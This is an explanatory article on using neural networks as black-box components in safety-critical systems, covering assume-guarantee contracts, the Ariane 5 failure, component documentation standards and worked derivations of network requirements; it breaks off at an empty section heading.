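# Using neural networks as black-box components: documented assumptions, contracts and system safety

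## What it means to rely on a component nobody fully understands

Engineers build most systems from parts they did not design and do not fully understand. A *component* is a part of a system that exchanges inputs and outputs with other parts through a defined *interface*, such as a set of pins or a function call. Engineers use a component as a *black box* when they rely on its observed or proved input-output behaviour without an account of its internal workings. This practice is old and mostly successful. It is harder with a neural network, because even the maker usually cannot explain how the network works inside, and the written description that normally comes with a part is missing.

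The μA7805, an ordinary three-pin regulator that turns an unsteady supply into a steady 5 volts, does come with such a description. According to its data sheet (Texas Instruments, 1976, last revised 2015), the output stays between 4.75 and 5.25 V if the input is 7 to 20 V, the load draws 5 mA to 1 A, the part gives off no more than 15 W of heat, and the chip inside is at 0 to 125 °C. The data sheet's figures all assume a small capacitor across the input and another across the output. A designer who meets these conditions can use the regulator without thinking about the transistors inside it.

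The conditions need care because they interact. With 20 V in and 1 A out, the regulator drops 15 V and turns about 15 W into heat, which is exactly the limit. But the data sheet gives a thermal resistance between the chip and the surrounding air of 19 °C per watt or more, depending on the package. Without a heat sink, 15 W would heat the chip by at least 285 °C. Someone who checked only voltage, current and power would break the temperature condition without noticing.

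The *operating range* is the inputs and conditions for which the manufacturer makes its claim. A part can survive some conditions outside this range. The regulator has an absolute maximum input of 35 V, and Applied EE's *What Can and Can't Be Treated as a Black Box*, a guide for circuit designers, warns that such a rating is only a damage threshold. At 30 V the chip should survive, but the manufacturer makes no claim about its output.

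A *neural network* is a function with many adjustable numbers, often millions or more. A training program changes the numbers little by little until the outputs match a collection of examples. Usually no one writes down what the finished function should do in every case. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts this with traditional design, where each component has a written functional specification; for a learned component, the specification is the training examples. These are always incomplete, since nobody can collect, for example, every possible camera image. For inputs that fall between the examples, safety depends on the network giving a suitably intermediate response, which is hard to ensure.

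Many networks also work in a *closed loop*, where a component's outputs change the world and so affect its later inputs. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, model a medical device of this kind. Its network takes in a patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and sets the next dose. That dose raises the drug concentration, which is an input when the network sets the following dose. A dose that is slightly too high may do no harm once but a lot of harm when the device repeats it, so checking the network's outputs one at a time can miss the danger.

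### Assumptions and guarantees

A *contract* consists of two statements about a component. The *assumption*, A, is the condition that the component's inputs or surroundings must meet for the contract to apply. The *guarantee*, G, is what must be true of the component's outputs when A holds, either always or with a stated probability. For the regulator, A is the list of limits on voltage, current, power and temperature, and G is an output of 4.75 to 5.25 V. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (Incer, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) likens contracts to data sheets and says they should describe what a component does but not how. A *label* is the document attached to a component, giving its contract, the evidence for the contract and the version of the component it applies to.

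A behaviour is one complete record of a component's inputs and outputs. Let M be the set of all behaviours the component can show, A the set of behaviours in which the contract's assumption holds, and G the set in which its guarantee holds. The component satisfies the contract when M ∩ A ⊆ G, meaning that whenever the assumption holds, so does the guarantee.

This is the logical reading of a contract, "if A then G", and it is weaker than it looks, because an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. If the regulator receives 40 V, which violates its assumption, it satisfies its contract whatever it outputs, even if it burns out. Any component, including one that does nothing, satisfies a contract whose assumption is never true.

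A safe design must therefore also ensure that the component's environment satisfies A. Some earlier work treated a contract only as the implication that if A holds, the component meets its guarantee. In *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, Cimatti and Tonetta (2014) instead treat it as two separate requirements, one on the component and one on its environment, and count a design as incorrect if the environment doesn't meet its requirement. If nobody checks the environment, the system can fail even when every part behaves as specified. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed this way in 1996, using software written for its predecessor's flight path.

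This second requirement matters even more for a neural network than for a chip. The dosing network's contract covers patients aged 18 to 89 with temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C. A temperature of 36.2 °C is normal in a healthy adult but falls outside that range. The network will still return a dose in the usual format, and nothing about the dose shows that the guarantee no longer applies.

### From program proofs to physical systems

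Contracts began as a way to reason about programs. In 1969, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, building on work by Robert Floyd, introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if the statement P is true before program Q starts, then R is true when it finishes. P is the precondition, and later writers call R the postcondition. Hoare's worked example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r. The proof shows, without any precondition, that at the end x = r + y × q and r is less than y. Yet if y is 0, the program subtracts zero forever. The theorem still holds because the notation covers only runs that finish, as Hoare states. In practice, a user who overlooked this proviso could wrongly take the proof as a guarantee that the program finishes.

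Hoare also noticed that such statements make parts interchangeable. A programmer can replace a subroutine with any other that meets the same criterion of correctness, and the proof of the larger program still holds.

The word "contract" came from Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains the idea using the example of a Paris courier. The customer hands over a parcel of at most 5 kg, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pays 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing to a customer whose parcel is too heavy. Likewise, in software, a broken precondition is a bug in the calling code, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the called routine.

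Meyer adds a "no hidden clauses" rule, under which a customer who meets the written conditions is entitled to the result. The rule is hard to honour with neural networks, because nobody knows everything that their answers depend on. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background, which was in effect an unwritten condition.

Researchers later extended contracts from programs to machines. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport developed a principle for combining the specifications of components into a specification of the whole, and *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) applied contracts to the computers inside physical products. In that model, a component has an interface, one or more pairs of assumptions and promises, and optionally an implementation. Engineers call reasoning from such pairs *assume-guarantee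 reasoning*. Benveniste, Damm and colleagues collected the theory in a monograph, *Contracts for System Design* (2018). A typical physical contract, from Cimatti and Tonetta's study of an aircraft wheel brake, limits the delay between pedal and brake to 10 time units, provided that two redundant pedal signals always agree and the system never has more than one fault.

Part of the motive for contracts was commercial. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) describes a company that splits a specification in two, builds one half itself and hands the other to a supplier. If the two contracts together imply the original specification, and each side meets its own, the halves will work when joined, even if neither side sees the other's design.

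### The two-part argument

The same division of labour is possible when the "supplier" is a training program. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it, and W a mathematical model of the physical world in which both operate. Let Φ (phi) be the safety property that the whole system should have. Daggitt and colleagues pick a property ψ (psi) that concerns the network alone, and split the safety proof in two:

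1. ψ(N): the network N has the property ψ.
2. For every function f, if ψ(f), then Φ(W(S(f))): the system is safe with any function that has ψ in the network's place.

For the dosing device, ψ requires that the current concentration plus the peak added by the new dose not exceed a safe limit. If the limit is 30 units and the current concentration is 22, the network may prescribe any dose that adds at most 8 at its peak. A *network verifier*, a program that proves or refutes that such a condition holds for every input in a given set, establishes the first part.

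The second part is a proof by induction over the doses. Before any dose, the concentration is zero. Suppose it has stayed within the limit up to some later dose. The schedule leaves enough time between doses for each one to pass its peak, so whatever remains from earlier doses can only fall. The new dose adds at most its own peak and, by ψ, the sum stays within the limit. The patient is therefore safe until the next dose, when the same reasoning applies.

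None of these steps depends on the dose coming from a neural network. They would work equally well with a lookup table, or with a function written to cause as much harm as ψ permits. An opaque component is usable because the rest of the system depends only on N having ψ, and a computer can sometimes check that by calculation even if nobody can explain why the network prescribes the doses it does. Daggitt and colleagues separate the network from the rest of the system in the same way in their model of a car staying on the road in a crosswind.

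Safety is all that this argument delivers, however. A network that prescribed next to nothing would satisfy the limit and leave the patient untreated.

### Where the argument can fail

The argument can fail because N does not satisfy ψ, because ψ is too weak, or because the model of the rest of the system is wrong.

If ψ is false of N, the second part no longer applies to the actual system. Even a formal proof leaves some room for this. In the dosing study, the proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof) accepts the network verifier's answer without checking it, so an error in the verifier would pass into the final theorem. The commoner danger is that engineers have no proof of ψ and rely on a good test score, which is usually an average. Suppose two networks estimate the distance to the car ahead in 1,000 test images, and safe braking requires an error of at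 most 1 metre every time:

- Network 1 is off by 0.1 m in 999 images and by 20 m in one. Its average error is 0.12 m, and it breaks the guarantee.
- Network 2 is off by 0.5 m in all 1,000 images. Its average error is 0.5 m, and it keeps the guarantee on every image tested.

Ordinary training can favour a network that is more accurate on average but less safe. The National Academies point out that learning algorithms traditionally minimise average error, and tend to improve accuracy on common cases while making mistakes on rare ones. They conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards.

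*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) extends contract theory to guarantees that hold with a stated probability, which allows for occasional errors. The rest of the system then has to be safe at that error rate. If a network's estimates are within 1 metre of the true value on 99.9% of images, and it processes ten images a second, its error will exceed 1 metre about 36 times an hour.

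A property that is too weak can make the second part false. Suppose ψ required only that no single dose exceed some fixed size. A function that always gave the largest permitted dose would satisfy ψ, but could still overdose a patient whose body had not cleared the earlier doses. An attempt to prove the second part would then fail, but the risk is that nobody tries. A verifier can prove with certainty that a network has a weak property, and the certificate looks impressive, but no conclusion about the patient follows from it. A more demanding ψ helps, but is harder for the network to satisfy.

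An error in the model is the worst of the three, because it can harm the patient even when both proofs are correct. The dosing proof covers any patient whose absorption and elimination rates are positive and unequal, but the verifier has to check the network with particular values for those rates. If a patient eliminates the drug more slowly than those values imply, a new dose will peak higher and later than calculated. A sensor that reads the concentration too low would also let the network prescribe too much, and the proof doesn't cover a nurse giving the next dose too early.

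## Writing down what a component does and what it assumes

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. One of its parts could not handle the rocket's horizontal speed. A nearly identical part was working without trouble on Ariane 4, and the specification for the Ariane 5 version did not include this limit.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the official report of the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, traced the loss to the inertial reference system. This unit measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends these measurements to the main computer, which steers the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two units with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other failed.

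### How a working part destroyed a new rocket

Before launch, an inertial unit has to work out which way is down and which way is north. The program that does this, called alignment, assumes the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, engineers let alignment continue for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. If a countdown stopped in its last seconds, they could restart it without repeating alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so the two rockets would have the same software. Alignment therefore ran through roughly the first 40 seconds of flight, when its results were meaningless.

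One of these results was the horizontal bias, a number related to the horizontal speed that the unit sensed. The program converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Converting a larger value causes an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program.

The engineers had found seven variables that could trigger this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's load within its limit of 80% of capacity. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times as fast.

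The failure then took less than three seconds:

1. At 36.7 seconds, the conversion failed in the backup unit. The specification told the unit to report any exception, store the details and shut down its processor, and it did.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed for the same reason. The main computer could not switch to the backup, which had already stopped.
3. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern. The main computer read this as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
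4. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. Air pressure tore off the boosters, and the rocket destroyed itself as designed.

Alignment would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

Shutting down makes sense if the danger is a random hardware fault, since the backup is then probably healthy, but it does not help if both units share a design error. The Board notes that the supplier followed the specification it had received.

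That specification is also why the tests missed the problem. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of it, so the supplier tested the unit rigorously against environmental conditions but never against the new rocket's countdown and flight path. Another team later ran many closed-loop simulations of the whole flight with real equipment, but replaced the two inertial units with software models. The project had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly on the grounds that they should already count as fully qualified. The Board considered the technical reasons valid but the decision risky. After the crash, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

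The Board also found that the specification did not state the restrictions on use that resulted from how the supplier built the unit. It wanted such a statement to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and thought that one would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. In contract terms, the unit's assumption was that the horizontal bias would fit into 16 bits for as long as alignment ran. Ariane 4 met this assumption, but nobody checked whether Ariane 5 did.

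### Would a written condition have saved it?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, answer "probably yes". They defend most of the decisions that led to the crash. The analysis of the seven variables was right for Ariane 4, and a programmer who has proved that something cannot happen is entitled not to check for it. They find it unacceptable that the project reused software without a precise specification attached to it. The limit on the horizontal bias appeared only in an obscure part of a mission document.

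They would have stated in the code, as a precondition of the conversion routine, that the horizontal bias must be no greater than a given maximum. Testers could then have switched on an automatic check of the precondition. More importantly, in their view, any competent review team would have checked every use of the routine against it. They concede that the project would probably have left the automatic check off in flight to save computing time.

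Ken Garlington, who developed flight-control software for military aircraft, was not convinced. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997), he points out that a precondition helps only if someone writes it correctly and the right people then read it, give it enough attention among all the other preconditions, and have the data to judge it. The Ariane engineers thought this overflow practically impossible, so they might never have written a condition about it.

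The proposed precondition also shows how easy it is to get one wrong. It has an upper limit but no lower one, so −40,000 would pass even though it doesn't fit into 16 bits. Units can also cause mistakes, because programs often rescale a number when they convert it. Garlington's sample program, which uses made-up figures, scales physical values from −25 to 25 to fill the whole 16-bit range, so 20 becomes 26,214. A programmer who forgot the scaling and set the maximum at 32,767 would let through a physical value of 26, which is too large to fit after scaling.

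Garlington's most damaging point is that, with the trajectory missing, a reviewer at the supplier would have had nothing to compare even a perfect precondition with. A realistic test of the whole system would have revealed the fault without any change to the code or its documentation.

Le Lann, in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, places the cause earlier still, before anyone wrote or reused any software. Alignment after lift-off had no purpose on Ariane 5, and only engineers who understood the whole rocket could know this. If they had specified that alignment must stop at lift-off, the faulty conversion would not have run in flight. The title refers to an imaginary rocket, halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, that the software would have suited. Flights 502 and 503 had alignment switched off after lift-off, and the failure did not recur.

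Garlington establishes that a written precondition isn't enough, and that a good test could also have caught this problem. A precondition can still be useful, and the Board itself thought that a declared limit would have helped. But Jézéquel and Meyer offer no evidence of how often reviewers catch such conflicts, so their "probably" is a guess. Le Lann is right that a correct requirement would have prevented the loss. The claim that the faulty requirement was the only cause is less convincing, because protecting the conversion would also have saved the rocket, even with the unneeded alignment program still running. Correcting the requirement also works only for functions that the new system doesn't need. If Ariane 5 had needed alignment in flight, someone would still have had to compare the limit with the rocket's speed.

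To check whether a component's limits hold in a new system, an engineer needs to know those limits and the values that will occur there, and someone must be clearly responsible for comparing the two. On Ariane 5, the limit was hard to find in the documentation, and the component's specification left out the rocket's trajectory. The inquiry board also asked for clearer responsibilities among the companies involved.

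### The fields of a label

A label needs eight fields to support this comparison. The table shows example entries for an invented perception network, a neural network that turns sensor data into an estimate of the system's state. This one uses a camera image to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead.

| Field | Specimen entry |
| --- | --- |
| Interface and units | Input: ten colour images per second, 1280 × 720 pixels, from camera model C at a height of 1.3 to 1.5 m. Output: distance in metres from the front bumper to the nearest vehicle in the same lane. |
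| Operating range | Motorways in daylight, dry or in light rain, at up to 130 km/h. The vehicle ahead is a car, van or lorry 5 to 80 m away. Excludes tunnels, snow, fog and a dirty lens. |
| Guarantee | The error is at most 1 m on at least 99.9% of images from the operating range. |
| Behaviour outside the range | No guarantee. The network still outputs a distance and gives no warning. |
| Evidence | The developer tested 3,000 images, each chosen at random from a different drive in the operating range, and kept those drives out of training. The largest error was 0.9 m. |
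| Confidence | 95%, if future drives resemble the recorded ones. |
| Version | Network weights 3.2 with image-processing software 1.4. A change to either voids the label. |
| Duties of the integrator | Check the camera's model and height. Detect conditions outside the operating range and ignore the network in them. Show that braking is safe at the stated error rate, including several errors in a row. |

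The *integrator* is whoever builds the component into a larger system. One of the integrator's many duties in this example, and an easy one to overlook, is to have another component establish that there is a vehicle ahead. The operating range requires a vehicle within 80 m, so an empty road is outside it. The network will still output a distance, and the car might brake unnecessarily.

The operating range is the hardest field to fill in. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) explains that a learned component's assumptions are implicit in its architecture and training data, and that its test data reflect assumptions about where people may use it. The developer therefore has to infer the operating range from the data. If none of the recorded drives included a car transporter, for example, listing "lorry" in the table claims more than the data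 support. Even a correct entry can be hard to apply, because the software receives pixels and has no direct measurement of "light rain".

Aviation engineers have tried to make this field more exact. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes the operating range in terms of data, whereas developers of self-driving cars usually start from scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing at night.

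The guarantee in the table limits the percentage of large errors, here about 36 an hour, but not how they are spread out. If they are scattered, the software can probably smooth them out by comparing neighbouring images. If all 36 come in a row, perhaps because of one unusual trailer, the car travels 130 m at full speed with a wrong distance. Both cases satisfy the guarantee, so the integrator has to consider several errors in a row. A better label would also limit how long a run of errors can last.

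The confidence entry is based on the chance of seeing no large errors in 3,000 independent tests. If the network made large errors on 0.1% of images, that chance would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, and a higher error rate would make it even lower. The tests have to be independent, so 3,000 consecutive images from a single five-minute drive would provide almost no evidence.

The failure of Ariane's inertial unit shows why a component's documentation must describe its behaviour outside the specified input range. The unit stopped working and sent a message that looked like data. The inquiry board recommended that sensors always keep sending their best estimate. A neural network already does this for any image it receives, but the receiving software also needs some indication of when the estimate is worthless.

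### Labels in established engineering

Data sheets for electronic parts, such as the voltage regulator's, come closest to this list. A network's operating range corresponds to their recommended conditions, but nothing corresponds to their absolute maximum ratings, since no image can physically damage a network. Misuse is therefore harder to notice, because a network outside its operating range keeps producing outputs as usual, while an overloaded chip may fail visibly.

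*Reusable Software Components* (2004), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out a detailed procedure for software, such as operating systems and libraries, that a developer wants to use in several aircraft. The guidance is voluntary, but a developer who follows it must write a data sheet summarising the component's functions, limitations, assumptions, configuration, supporting data and open problem reports, along with any safety concerns at its interfaces. The FAA lists the guidance as active.

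The guidance divides the work between a component's developer and its integrator in a way that would suit neural networks. Aviation software has to meet the objectives in a standard called DO-178B. For each objective, the developer states whether the component meets it fully, partly or not at all, what assumptions that claim depends on, and what the integrator still has to do. The developer cannot claim full credit for an objective if the integrator has any work left on it, even if the instructions for that work are complete. The integrator must then confirm the assumptions, examine the open problem reports for their effect on the new aircraft, and report any problems in service to the developer. The developer keeps a list of everyone who uses the component.

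Several of these rules apply directly to Ariane. The FAA warns that acceptance in one project does not count as approval in another. It also treats functions that a new system no longer needs as a common problem of reuse, and expects the developer to plan for switching them off. In Ariane's case, the unneeded function was alignment after lift-off.

Car makers have a similar arrangement under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A supplier may develop a "safety element out of context", a part not designed for a particular vehicle. The supplier writes down its assumptions about what a vehicle would require of the part and what surroundings it would provide. The vehicle maker later checks these assumptions against the real design. If one is false, someone must change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference is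 harmless.

In *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems*, Sljivo (2018) argues that whoever reuses a safety-relevant component needs to reuse its safety argument and evidence as well as its contract. Sljivo also separates contracts that apply in every system from those that apply only in some. For the distance network, the 1-metre limit might apply in every car, and a guarantee about tinted windscreens only in a few.

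In all these cases the maker of the component writes the label. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, also covers components that arrive without one. It calls them "software of unknown provenance", meaning general-purpose software not developed for a medical device, or older software without adequate development records. Except in the lowest risk class, the device maker must specify what the software has to do and how well, and what hardware and software it needs to run. The device maker must also review any published list of the software's known faults. A neural network downloaded from a public website fits the definition well. The user can state what the device needs from the network, but can hardly reconstruct its operating range without access to the training data.

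### What developers of neural components have to document

The model card is the best-known format for documenting neural networks. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2019) proposed it as a short document to accompany a trained model. It describes the model's intended uses, uses to avoid, training and test data, and performance broken down by relevant conditions or groups of people. Model cards spread quickly, and the public model library Hugging Face made them a standard part of its pages.

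Many developers, however, leave the most useful parts of a model card blank. In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), Liang and colleagues found that developers who posted cards on Hugging Face most often filled in the section on training and least often those on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact. An integrator needs the evaluation and limitations to judge whether a model suits a new system, and a description of its training is of little help. Even a complete card usually gives past scores but no guarantee of future behaviour or list of the user's duties. The European Union's AI Act has since made some documentation compulsory for general-purpose models.

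Researchers at the University of York developed a more demanding method, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). A developer who follows it produces a structured argument that the component is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe its six stages:

1. Describe the system and its operating environment, and decide which safety requirements fall to the learned component.
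2. Translate these into requirements that machine-learning engineers can work with, such as acceptable rates of missed objects and false alarms.
3. Set requirements for the data and justify them.
4. Train the model and keep a record of the development.
5. Verify the model against the requirements from stage 2.
6. Integrate it into the system, test it in operational scenarios and log its erroneous behaviour.

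Stage 3 has no counterpart in ordinary software engineering. It requires the data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. For example, a security camera that works around the clock needs both day and night images, and they should come from the same camera model as the one in use. If a later stage shows that the model does not meet a requirement, the developer returns to an earlier stage.

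AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements from stage 1 are correct, and leaves the evidence for this to the safety case for the whole system. A developer could therefore complete every stage and still have a component that is unsafe in the vehicle it is used in, like the Ariane 4 software that was reused on Ariane 5.

Imrie and colleagues extend the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their example is a small simulated delivery vehicle. It must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its goal before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and avoid an obstacle. These requirements apply to whole journeys, and a single action, such as turning left, is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, so the guarantee has to cover sequences of actions.

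Their third requirement also shows how hard it is to word a guarantee. It specifies an absence of collisions "with probability of 0.1". This presumably means that the probability of a collision must be at most 0.1, but read literally, it could also mean that the vehicle has to avoid the obstacle only one time in ten.

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which has a lower status than a full international standard. It covers AI in the safety-related electronics of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It concentrates on machine learning in general and, according to ISO's summary, does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking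 and Zöllner (2026) still rate its guidance on the risks of machine learning as the most comprehensive among the standards they compared. ISO 26262 does not mention deep neural networks.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system and the trained model in it, while ISO 26262 applies to the whole vehicle function and all the conventional parts. Safety requirements pass from the vehicle function down to the AI system. If the AI system cannot meet them, perhaps because suitable data are too hard to find, the engineers have to change the design around it, for example by narrowing the operating conditions or adding a second sensor.

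Skoglund and colleagues try this out on a network that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. A simple conventional program watches the voltage and temperature, and can block the network's output before the battery overheats. This program can take over all responsibility for safety only if it can catch every way the network might fail. Engineers could then check the program by traditional means and leave the network without any safety guarantee. Some faults, such as an estimate stuck at a plausible value, are hard to catch from outside, so the network's own label has to cover them.

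Aviation has no settled rules yet. EASA (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, described the state of its work to a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026:

- Its concept paper on AI reached Issue 02 in March 2024. This version covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. In the paper itself, EASA cautions that the objectives are not yet definitive or detailed guidance.
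- A proposed Issue 03 followed in June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August.
- In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act. A second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply them to each area of aviation, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

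EASA suggests that authorities ask an applicant for information similar to the fields of a label. They should ask where the boundaries of the intended operating range lie, what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and borderline conditions as well as normal ones, and how the operator will notice if performance declines in service. The amount of evidence should depend on how much depends on the output. A software tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently checks everything it produces.

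Some pilots want more than documentation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents them, objects to "black box" systems whose processing and decisions nobody can understand or track. EASA is more flexible and asks for a level of explanation that suits the safety and operational context, so good documentation and strong evidence might be enough for some components.

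*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives for the operating range of a learned component but does not specify the tools or processes for meeting them, so applicants have to find their own. The framework it proposes starts with how and where people will use the whole system, then breaks the system down into functions and derives the network's operating range from them.

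## Working out what the rest of the system needs from the network

The example label in the previous section guarantees a distance error of at most 1 metre on 99.9% of images. This could be far more accurate than a car needs or not nearly accurate enough, depending on how hard the car can brake, how large a gap it keeps and what its software does with a wrong distance.

Developers can't tell whether a network's score on test images is high enough until they work out what the rest of the system needs from the network. In the two-part argument, this means deriving the network property ψ from the safety property Φ and a model of everything except the network. Developers often train the network and measure its score first, but they will then be tempted to choose whatever ψ the network already satisfies.

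### From a safety target to a miss rate

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives a requirement for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A camera sends images to a network that detects the sign. The pilots should see the sign themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance tolerates at most once in 1,000 flight hours. After allowing for other possible causes of a missing warning and for an average of two signs per flight, Pai arrives at a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000.

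The plane's movement determines how much time the network has. The plane taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to work from 85 metres away. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the plane travels 46 metres in that time, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, and the design allows for 12 images in that time. Ordinary software then confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12.

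The system therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in 7 or more of the 12 images. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, and the images are independent, the chance of missing the sign is the sum of C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k) for k from 7 to 12, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. This chance reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement for p at 10%, which gives a chance of about 5 in 100,000.

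A detector that misses one image in ten is good enough for this aircraft because the software votes across several images. If the software relied on a single image, the same network would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that the images are independent. Successive images of a sign look alike, and low sun that hides it in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, all 12 images succeed or fail together and voting doesn't help. Pai concedes that the images are not independent, but argues that the formula is still a valid way to set the requirement, as long as nobody uses it to show that the network meets it. Pai also keeps the original limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 as a separate requirement. The argument holds only if the developer tests whole sequences of images against that limit, because a network that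 passed only the test on single images could still be far too dangerous.

### By hand: a car in a crosswind

When the rest of the system is simple enough, an engineer can derive an exact requirement with a few lines of algebra. Boyer, Green and Moore posed a well-known example in *The use of a formal simulator*, an early computer-checked proof that a control program keeps a vehicle within three units of a straight course in a changing crosswind. Daggitt and colleagues replace the control program with a neural network. In each time step of their model:

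1. The wind speed changes by at most 1.
2. The car moves sideways by its own sideways velocity plus the wind speed.
3. A sensor measures how far the car is from the middle of the road, with an error of at most 0.25.
4. The network receives this reading, x0, and the previous one, x1, and outputs a change in the car's velocity.

In *Vehicle*, an earlier paper from the same group (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024), the road is 6 metres wide, so the car must stay within 3 metres of the middle.

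Suppose the car was at position a one step ago and is now at b. Its velocity and the wind together moved it by b − a. If neither changed, they would move it by the same amount again, to 2b − a. Let c be the network's output and d the change in the wind. Then:

next position = 2b − a + c + d

With a perfect sensor, the ideal output would be −2b + a, which returns the car to the middle apart from the new change in the wind. But the network receives only the readings x0 = b + e and x1 = a + f, where e and f are the sensor's errors. Daggitt and colleagues therefore require an output close to −2x0 + x1:

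|c + 2x0 − x1| < 1.25, whenever x0 and x1 are both between −3.25 and 3.25

If r is the amount by which the network deviates from the ideal, then c = −2x0 + x1 + r. Substituting this into the formula for the next position makes a and b cancel:

next position = d + f − 2e + r

The change in the wind contributes at most 1, the previous sensor error 0.25, the current sensor error 0.5 because it counts twice, and the network just under 1.25. Since 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 3, the car stays on the road.

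The next sensor reading is then at most 3 + 0.25 = 3.25. This is the largest reading the network's contract covers, so the contract also applies in the following step, and the same argument works again. In Imandra's account of the original problem, everything starts at zero, so the first gust moves the car by at most 1 metre. By induction, the car never leaves the road.

The budget has no slack, and a slightly worse sensor is enough to break it. If the error can reach 0.30, the sum becomes 1 + 0.30 + 0.60 + 1.25 = 3.15. The contract also no longer covers every reading, since a car 3 metres from the middle could produce a reading of 3.30. The car can in fact leave the road in three steps:

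| Step | Wind | Position | Sensor reading | Network's output | New velocity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.1 | | | |

The network satisfies its contract throughout. In step 1 its output is ideal, and in step 2 it deviates by 1.2, which is within the limit. A network verifier would have correctly approved this network, but the approval would be useless with the new sensor.

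The algebra also shows how to repair the design. If the sensor's largest error is s metres, the network may deviate by at most 2 − 3s metres. When s is 0.30, the limit is 1.1 metres, and the contract must cover readings up to 3.30 metres. Every extra 10 centimetres of sensor error reduces the allowed deviation by 30 centimetres, and at 67 centimetres of sensor error no network could meet the requirement. An engineer can use this to decide whether to buy a better sensor or train a better network.

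A different safety property would need a different contract. Boyer, Green and Moore also proved that their vehicle returns to its course once the wind has been steady for four steps. The network's contract doesn't guarantee this. Even with a perfect sensor and no change in the wind, the network could meet its contract and still keep the car more than a metre off course forever.

The model's simplifications also carry over to the proof. The car has no width, and the model limits how fast the wind changes but not how strong it gets. If the wind rose by 1 in each of 50 steps, the car would have to move sideways at about 50 metres per step to stay in place, which the proof assumes is possible.

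### By algorithm: taxiing an aircraft

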